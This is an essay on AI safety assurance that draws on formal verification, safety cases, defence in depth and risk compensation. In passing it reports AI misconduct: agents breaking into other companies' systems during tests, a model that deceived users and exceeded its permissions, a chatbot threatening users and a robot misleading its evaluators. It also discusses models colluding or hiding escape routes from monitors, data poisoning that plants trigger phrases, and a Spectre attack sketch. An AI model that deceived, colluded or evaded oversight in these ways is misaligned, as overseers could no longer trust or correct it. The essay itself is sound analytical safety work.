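A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody tested. A well-known example concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Klein and colleagues described the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote an exact specification of what the kernel may do. Then, with a program that checks each step of a proof, they showed that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code never do anything else. If B(code) is the set of everything the code could do and B(spec) is the set of everything the specification allows, they proved that

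B(code) ⊆ B(spec).

The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools, compared with a little over two for designing and writing the kernel. Testing and early use had found 16 faults in the code, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144.

If the password server runs on seL4, an attacker who takes over the web-facing program cannot use a fault in the kernel's C code to read the password checker's memory. The proof does not cover the checker itself, which might still let everyone in after an error. Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the compiler, a few hundred lines of low-level code and the processor worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumed that the processor worked correctly.

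In January 2018, researchers disclosed a family of processor flaws called Spectre. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called the cache.

Suppose a program checks that a number in a request is within an allowed range before looking anything up. An attacker sends many valid numbers, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass, and then sends an invalid number that points to a secret. The processor runs ahead of the check, reads one byte of the secret and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to fetch. It then cancels the work, but the place it fetched is now faster to read than the others. The attacker times all 256 to learn the byte, and can repeat the attack for the next one.

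Spectre did not reveal a mistake in the seL4 proof. The processors produced the results their manuals described, but neither the manuals nor the proof covered how long each step took. The proof's assumptions made clear that safety depended on the hardware, but someone who had heard only that seL4 was "proved correct" could have had a false sense of security.

### Safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

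Engineers rarely prove a whole system correct. In many safety-critical industries, they instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965. A reactor's operators might list the ways it could cause harm, such as losing the pumps that cool it. They judge how likely and how severe each one is, add protections such as backup generators, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They start the case during design and keep revising it until the reactor closes.

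Engineers also have to decide what the case covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that they draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which it will operate. For the password server, the boundary would include backups of the password file but not the users' laptops. Engineers who draw it too narrowly overlook risks they could have reduced, and those who draw it too widely have to answer for things they cannot control.

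Aviation shows how a safety case differs from a test report. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they did not crash in tests. Engineers do test how propellers withstand bird strikes, but this is one step in a longer argument that the aircraft is safe.

Similarly, if 10,000 attacks on the password server have failed, its owners still have to explain why those attacks resemble the ones they expect. Feakins and colleagues found that one published safety case for AI lacked such an explanation. It claimed that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks and supported this with evidence but no argument.

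A safety case can also merely confirm what the people who wrote it already believe, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore missed the best opportunity to find design flaws that had been there for decades.

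AI researchers could make the same mistake. Asking them to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, replies in the same article that they have made his own thinking clearer and led him to consider failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to happen in use. Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to cases written at the end.

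### Which practices carry over to AI?

Security practices that restrict a system from outside carry over best to AI, because developers can use them without understanding how the system works inside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then applied least privilege more strictly by reducing standing access rights, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and isolating untrusted code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that its most advanced models should train with no live internet access.

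Least privilege protects people less once they start using the model, because an agent that books travel or repairs software needs access to accounts and files. OpenAI acknowledges that it relies more on alignment and on controls around the model as access widens. If clean test results have made the developer overconfident about alignment, that overconfidence matters most after release, when the strictest restrictions no longer apply.

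Fail-safe defaults also apply to AI development. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In September 2026, it also proposed that training pause automatically when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The password checker follows the same rule, but it refuses immediately when it cannot read its file. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign of trouble, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

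Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to follow in behavioural testing, because a test may become useless if the model recognises it, whereas a good hash function stays secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Evaluators therefore depend on hiding from models that they are being tested, which models are increasingly able to guess. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block further progress. Tracking this gives developers a way to notice when a model may have recognised a test, although the tests still depend on secrecy.

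A proof like seL4's needs a complete specification, and nobody has one for a language model. Engineers can state exactly what it means to keep two programs' memory apart, but not which answers would help someone build a weapon, since that depends on what the person already knows. Researchers can prove narrower facts about some networks, for example that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter the label the network gives it.

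seL4's designers also planned the kernel with the proof in mind, while nobody designed today's language models that way. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* is sceptical that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that its makers did not design for formal verification.

Engineers also cannot check a neural network's parts one by one. The password checker does one job, so its owners can inspect it separately. In a network, each behaviour depends on many internal numbers, which can each affect many other behaviours. No separate component refuses dangerous requests, so developers cannot certify one and then leave it alone. A patch may also move the flaw elsewhere, as happened with KataGo's defences against cyclic attacks.

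Safety margins for AI are difficult to set for a similar reason. The owners of the password server can calculate how much work each extra word creates for a thief. AI developers can count the hours a red team has spent, but they cannot calculate how many more hours an attacker would need.

The practice of using independent attack teams carries over to AI safety, and AI systems can join those teams. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their restrictions. These models may find weaknesses that people would miss. But a misaligned model might have a reason not to report a way out, so the reliability of a clean result would depend partly on the model's alignment. The restrictions are meant to protect against failures of that same alignment.

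Developers can only partly recover from deploying a faulty model. They can withdraw it from their own service, but they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Other models may also have learned from it. OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so they can undo its influence.

### Safety cases for AI

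Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four arguments that a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The developer's controls would prevent one.
- The system is trustworthy, even though it could cause one.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

A system's inability to cause serious harm is probably the easiest safety argument to test, but a developer can no longer use it once its systems become capable enough. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so it could no longer rely on Astra being unable to carry out serious attacks.

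Arguments that an AI system is trustworthy resemble a cryptographer's reduction, but their assumptions are less tested. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a system trained through debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a judge chooses the winner. The case depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Listing these claims shows what researchers would need to establish, but the case depends on unsolved research problems, whereas Rabin's proof depends on a mathematical problem that experts have long tried to solve.

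OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It called for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run continues on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The lack of numerical assurances, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, is another obstacle.

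The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, but they partly address a complaint by Feakins and colleagues, who found that AI safety cases concentrated on the decision to release a system and neglected earlier choices. They also offer some protection against paper safety. Several senior people would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Reviewers would record dissents through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. However, the reviewers named in these proposals work for the company that wants the model.

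In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of risks, which is also the weakness of ordinary paranoia. He wanted developers to count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. A bank would similarly investigate an employee who tried to open the vault, even if the lock held.

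Long also notes that safety engineers usually study harm from a system's intended use, not from deliberate misuse. Engineers writing a nuclear safety case can estimate the probability that a pump will fail by accident, but an attacker or a scheming AI may look for the one situation the case left out. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate.

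By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Less than two months earlier, it had called full safety cases an aspiration. The announcement is good evidence that the company now writes safety cases, but it does little to show that they meet a nuclear operator's standards.

### Can developers add security later?

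The fictional security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that developers cannot add robustness to software as an afterthought. An attacker can exploit any part of the system they can reach and anything that part interacts with, so adding a password lock to an insecure operating system leaves most of the problem in place. She says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, cannot do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code. For a novel project, she expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. The dialogue offers no data for these estimates.

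Qubes, another security-focused operating system, avoids part of the difficulty by running ordinary programs in separate compartments. Its security depends mainly on the layer that keeps the compartments apart. Its designers had to build that layer carefully, but they did not have to rewrite every program that runs in the compartments.

PayPal's history is a more direct answer, because the company learned security while under attack. Its founders did not expect fraud to be a major problem, but by mid-2000 the company was losing more than $10 million a month to it, as co-founder Peter Thiel recalls in *Zero to One* (2014). PayPal wrote software to cancel suspicious payments automatically, but the thieves changed their tactics within an hour or two. The company then had the software flag suspicious payments for people to judge, which worked much better. PayPal survived and became known for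 fighting fraud.

A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue describes a medical equipment company that put one of its own developers in charge of security, let him hire consultants and sent him to hackers' conferences. After some years, he could tell good security work from bad and recruit real specialists. At another company, the people who had learned these skills left because they had too little influence.

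PayPal is only one case, and people are less likely to hear about companies that failed to learn in time. It was also easier for PayPal to learn because each fraud cost a limited amount of money, the losses showed up in the accounts, and the company could repay its customers.

Yudkowsky's professional accepts late repairs under similar conditions, saying that fixing bugs as they appear can be the right choice for software that cannot destroy anything important. She also asks whether the drones carry only a little of the company's cash and whether staff check paper receipts every day. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, because PayPal shows that a company can add security late if it can notice its early failures and recover from them, and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with systems where a company cannot do both.

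AI developers disagree about whether to rely on trial and error to find what their tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a long-running model had failed in ways its evaluations had missed. The company had given only limited internal access, so it could pause the model, build new tests and monitoring, and restore access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the experience supported releasing models gradually and learning from their use. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, later resigned and argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He thinks AI systems are becoming too powerful for trial and error.

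OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face break-in suggest that developers can add containment late. The company put stronger barriers around its existing models, much as Qubes puts barriers around ordinary programs. But the work caused significant costs and delays, and many training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to the new environments.

Misalignment in the model itself was harder to repair from outside. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it deceived users and exceeded its permissions more than the previous model had. The company planned to go back to the underlying model and train it again.

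## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a reliable one?

Developers who are unsure how well they have trained a model can put other safeguards around it. This approach, called defence in depth, is the main answer to the argument that an adversary needs only one flaw, because someone who gets past one safeguard still has to get past the rest. How much the extra safeguards help depends largely on whether they fail under the same conditions.

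### The Swiss cheese model

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are the weaknesses. A hole in one slice seldom causes an accident, because the next slice usually covers it. But the holes keep opening, closing and moving, and accidents happen when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

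The layers in the Swiss cheese model came from nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and James Reason drew the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese.

Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by the people operating the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers or managers build in, sometimes years before anything goes wrong. A single latent condition can weaken many layers. If a power station's managers cut the maintenance budget, the alarms, the pumps and the backup generators may all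 deteriorate.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a simple picture that people in different jobs can share and that includes senior managers' decisions. James Reason's account of latent conditions allows for barriers that fail together. But the picture doesn't show how likely that is, and someone who knows only the picture could easily assume that it would take a rare coincidence.

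AI companies have adopted the approach because they have no single safeguard they can rely on. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, no one measure is likely to make AI safe, so the company stacks several, as engineers do in aerospace and nuclear power. An accident would then require all of them to fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, draw the approach as four slices of cheese:

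- training that makes the model less likely to misbehave
- filters and other controls in the finished product
- monitoring after release
- society's ability to resist or recover from harm.

Each safeguard has large gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who get ten attempts can bypass safeguards about half the time. They also describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it misbehave in response to a chosen phrase. In Reason's terms, this vulnerability is a latent condition because it can lie dormant until somebody uses the phrase.

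### The arithmetic of shared failures

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

0.1^10 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If the failures coincide perfectly, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, the chance stays at 10%. The other nine safeguards add nothing.

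Real safeguards usually lie between these extremes. In a simple common-cause model, each of n layers fails with probability p, and a share s of its failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once. The rest are independent. The chance that all the layers fail is then approximately

sp + ((1 − s)p)^n.

Suppose two layers each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both. They then fail together about 0.11% of the time, with 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.008% from independent failures that coincide. A company that assumed independence would multiply 1% by 1% and get 0.01%, underestimating the risk about elevenfold.

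| Number of layers | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 0.1% |

Even with some shared failures, the second layer cuts the risk by a factor of nine. The third does almost nothing, because the shared cause makes it fail too. If a tenth of the failures of Dung and Mai's ten safeguards were shared, all ten would fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times more often than if they were independent.

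Two weak layers that fail independently can therefore beat two strong ones whose failures share a cause. If each layer fails 3% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.09% of the time. That is slightly better than the 0.11% in the example above, although each layer fails three times as often.

Testing each layer separately cannot reveal shared causes of failure, so developers have to run the same inputs through every layer and count how often all of them fail together. By the rule of three, they would need about 30 billion tests without a joint failure to support a claimed joint failure rate of one in ten billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise concludes that, at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

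### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, they would make different mistakes and their versions would fail independently. In this method, called multi-version or N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those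 of another version they had already tested heavily.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. The common faults occurred at both universities, and a programmer with professional experience of similar systems made several of them.

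Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI safeguards, the flaws that remain after each layer's own tests are more likely than average to be shared by other layers.

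The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for others. They concluded that multi-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) later reviewed the evidence and reported that the failures of separately written programs were strongly correlated in experiments, but that systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

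Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again. Programs from a single model may well share more mistakes than programs by 27 students, because they all come from the same training.

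### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked whether alignment techniques have the same problem. They looked at seven:

- **Human feedback:** safety training based on people's ratings.
- **AI feedback:** the same, with a model doing the rating.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
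- **Debate:** AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers. Developers train better helpers on the results and repeat the process.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
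- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- **High cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often because it makes the system less capable.
- **Capability gains:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
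- **Early deception:** a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad behaviour makes the model misbehave in general.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and dangerously in others.

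"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | High cost | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
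| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to today's models, and also the most alike. All three share five weaknesses, and the last two have identical lists of weaknesses. They all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text, and they need a supervisor who can recognise a good answer. A developer who used them together would have three safeguards that could fail for the same reasons.

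Dung and Mai consider bad generalisation one of the most pressing research problems because it affects every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses as safeguards, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Companies in a race are unlikely to accept these limitations, but Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

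Dung and Mai see more immediate promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Bad generalisation is the only condition under which both fail, because representation engineering withstands most of the other conditions that defeat debate, and debate withstands early deception. But this comparison considers each condition separately. A model that deceived its developers from early on and also colluded with its opponent in the debate would defeat both. The two conditions could easily occur together, since a model hiding its aims has a reason to collude. As far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

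The table records the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, rather than measurements. They call their analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change it. A "yes" means a non-negligible chance of failure, which could be 2% or 90%, and the table doesn't show how often each condition is likely to arise. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion.

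Some table entries also conflict with the text. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Scientist AI's weakness to capability gains is "unclear" in the table but definite in the text. For representation engineering, the text first calls bad generalisation a key weakness and later says that early deception is the only one. The advantage of the more demanding techniques depends partly on these entries, but the similarity of the three less demanding ones does not.

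Dung and Mai's table leaves out monitoring, testing and controls that limit what a misaligned model can do. They regard these as promising additions because such measures work so differently from training. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon can still work when the model's training has generalised badly. The table therefore shows that a stack made only of today's training methods would be weak, but not that companies' whole set of safeguards is weak.

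### Attackers choose the conditions

Weaknesses that the safeguards share matter more against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can choose the conditions under which all the safeguards are weakest.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's directory of names. Fires at different sites are close to independent, so accidents would almost never disable all 13. Someone attacking the buildings would need roughly 13 times the effort of attacking one. If each server had its own well-chosen password, guessing them all would also take 13 times the work. But if the servers ran the same software, an attacker who found a back door in it could break into all 13 with hardly more effort than breaking into one.

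They express the general point with a formula from research on software reliability. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that safeguard A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for safeguard B. Averaged over all the attacks that occur, A misses a share Q_A and B misses a share Q_B. If nothing else links their failures on any given attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

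The last term is the covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B, and negative when each safeguard is good at catching what the other misses. When it is negative, the pair does better than two independent safeguards would.

In an invented example, two filters each miss 10% of attacks on average. Half of the attacks are in Swahili and half are in a made-up code.

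| Pair of filters | Both miss a random attack | Both miss the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss 19% in Swahili and 1% in code | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| Both miss 10% of each kind | 1% | 1% |
| One misses 19% in Swahili and 1% in code, the other the reverse | 0.19% | 0.19% |

An attacker who learns that both filters are weak in Swahili will write every request in Swahili and succeed 3.61% of the time. If the filters have opposite weaknesses, neither kind of request works better than the other, and the attacker's success rate is 19 times lower.

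Even if developers halved the miss rates of both filters in the first pair but left them weak in the same language, the attacker would still succeed 0.9% of the time, nearly five times as often as against the unimproved pair with opposite weaknesses. So a layer that fails for different reasons than the existing ones can add more protection than a stronger layer of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini call deliberately choosing such layers "tailored diversity", and recommend making each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

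To choose layers in this way, developers need to know how each safeguard performs against each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people who tested intrusion detection systems often published only an average. In the example, every filter's average is 10%, so a company that saw only averages could not tell the best pair from the worst.

Diverse safeguards still do not stop a patient attacker. At 0.19% per attempt, an attacker who makes about 1,600 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through, and needs only about 83 attempts for the same chance against the pair that is weak in Swahili. The attacker may also find a kind of request that nobody thought to test. Closing suspicious accounts is still useful because it limits the number of attempts.

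If the adversary is the AI system itself, safeguards that rely on similar AI systems are the most likely to fail together. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both copies could share a blind spot, or a hidden aim that leads the monitor not to report misbehavior. A simple rule that cuts off internet access has neither problem, though it will have other flaws.

### Safeguards that are switched off

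Safeguards protect people only while they are running, and AI companies do not always run them on internal models. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that internal models often lack safeguards and have not had much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name a particular case.

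Two companies have acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards, according to Gioino. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. Both statements concern test runs, so they don't show how often employees use unprotected models in everyday work.

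Testers can have good reason to remove safeguards, since a filter that blocks dangerous answers also hides what the model can do. But removing them makes failure more likely. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in a thousand uses. If testers turn off two, the remaining layer fails once in ten. A safety case for the public product would not cover that test, even though the model is the same.

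A decision to turn off safeguards can remove several layers at once, so the layers don't always fail independently. Gioino adds that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Companies can also layer safeguards on the models they use internally. After pausing the long-running model whose failures its tests had missed, OpenAI rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. The new monitoring checks where a whole sequence of actions is leading, as well as whether each action is allowed. It can catch a model that breaks a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, which a check on single actions would miss.

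## Can a safety measure raise the total risk?

A safety measure can work as its developers claim and still leave people in more danger, as happened when the hospital's managers dropped the doctor's review. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a protective measure makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. A safety measure might also raise the total risk by delaying a failure until the system is powerful enough to do more harm.

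### How safety work can mislead people

Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which alignment work can make people underestimate risk. The simplest is that people misjudge a single system. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluators believe it was holding the object. Companies can also misjudge how well a system will withstand manipulation by its users. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after people got it to post abusive messages.

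A safety measure that works on today's systems can also mislead people about future ones. If safety training makes current chatbots harmless, the public may conclude that AI in general is safe. Governments might then put off rules they will need once more capable systems arrive and the same training stops working.

Some companies may do safety work mainly to look responsible, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Safety-washing can improve a company's reputation and help it avoid regulation or boycotts. Outsiders may find it hard to recognise. Many alignment methods also make products more useful, so a company can present ordinary product development as safety research. Guest and colleagues suggest that independent experts assess such claims and publish their findings. They also want developers to make clear when a method may not work on more capable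 systems.

### Warning shots that a fix prevents

A warning shot is a visible failure, small enough to survive, that leads people to take a danger more seriously. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used existing safety training to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode made many more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm.

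Whether a warning shot does more good than harm depends on how likely people are to act on it. Suppose a small failure does 1 unit of harm, and there is a 10% chance of a later catastrophe that would do 1,000 units. If the small failure leads to new rules that cut this chance to 8%, it prevents 20 units of expected harm, and a patch that prevents the failure does more harm than good. But if only one such failure in 50 leads to new rules, each failure prevents only 0.4 units on average, and the patch is worth having.

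Developers can sometimes fix the flaw and still warn people by publishing what the system did before the fix. Researchers can also build a misaligned model on purpose, as Hubinger's team did with its sleeper agents, and show people how it behaves. A published report may get less attention than a chatbot that threatens its users, but it doesn't require leaving the public exposed to a known flaw.

### The dangerous valley

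People may take more risk when a system becomes safer even if they know exactly how dangerous it still is. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to benefit.

Suppose the release of a system is worth 10 to its developer and 20 to society as a whole, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear 50. If r is the chance of a catastrophe, the developer's expected gain is

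10 − 50r,

and society's is

20 − 1,000r.

The developer will therefore release the system if the risk is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer release it? | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 19% | Yes | 0.5 | −170 |
| 10% | Yes | 5 | −80 |
| 1% | Yes | 9.5 | 10 |

Safety work that cuts the risk from 50% to 10% leaves society 80 worse off, because the developer would not have released the system at 50%. If the work continues until the risk is 1%, society ends up 10 better off. If the risk starts at 15%, the developer would release the system anyway, so cutting the risk to 10% reduces society's loss by 50.

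Guest and colleagues suggest several ways to keep developers out of the valley. One is licensing, which in this example would let a regulator forbid any release with a risk above 2%. Another is a "windfall clause", under which developers redistribute profits above some very high level. If the developer kept only 1 of its 10 in profit, it would release the system only if the risk were below 2%. It would make the same choice if it kept all 10 but were liable for 500 of the cost of a catastrophe.

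These remedies depend on someone knowing the risk. A developer that would have to pay 500, but believes a 10% risk is only 1%, will still release the system, and society will still lose 80. Changing incentives does not correct a false sense of security, and accurate information would not have kept the developer out of the valley in the original example.

### How much extra risk will a developer take?

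The economist Phil Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), works out how a single developer would respond to safety work done by others. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the system that the developer chooses to release. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S).

Trammell sets the value of a catastrophe at 0 and the value of survival at C + k, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximise

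e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no release at all if S is less than k. Once there is enough safety work to make a release worthwhile, the chance of survival is therefore

P = e^(k/S − 1).

If k is positive, the chance of survival falls as S rises, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Trammell compares safety work to a price cut on capability. Each extra unit of capability reduces safety by less, so the developer chooses more capability. If k is zero, the two effects cancel and the chance of survival stays at about 37%, however much safety work people do.

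This result assumes that more capability is always worth more to the developer. Trammell considers that unrealistic and also examines the case where capability has a limit. In the table below, k is 1 and the developer gains nothing from raising C above 9.

| Safety work, S | Capability released, C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |
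| 20 | 9 | 64% |
| 100 | 9 | 91% |

The risk rises until the developer reaches the limit, and then falls. Aircraft seem to have followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be hardly any crashes. Planes had to become fairly safe before enough people flew for many to die in crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from a pilot who flies recklessly.

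Trammell's developer can understand the danger correctly and still accept more risk, because the system has become valuable enough to justify it. Others who would suffer in a catastrophe may disagree. Overconfidence can raise the risk further. If k is zero and the developer overestimates the amount of safety work done by a factor of two, it chooses twice the capability, and the chance of survival falls from 37% to 14%.

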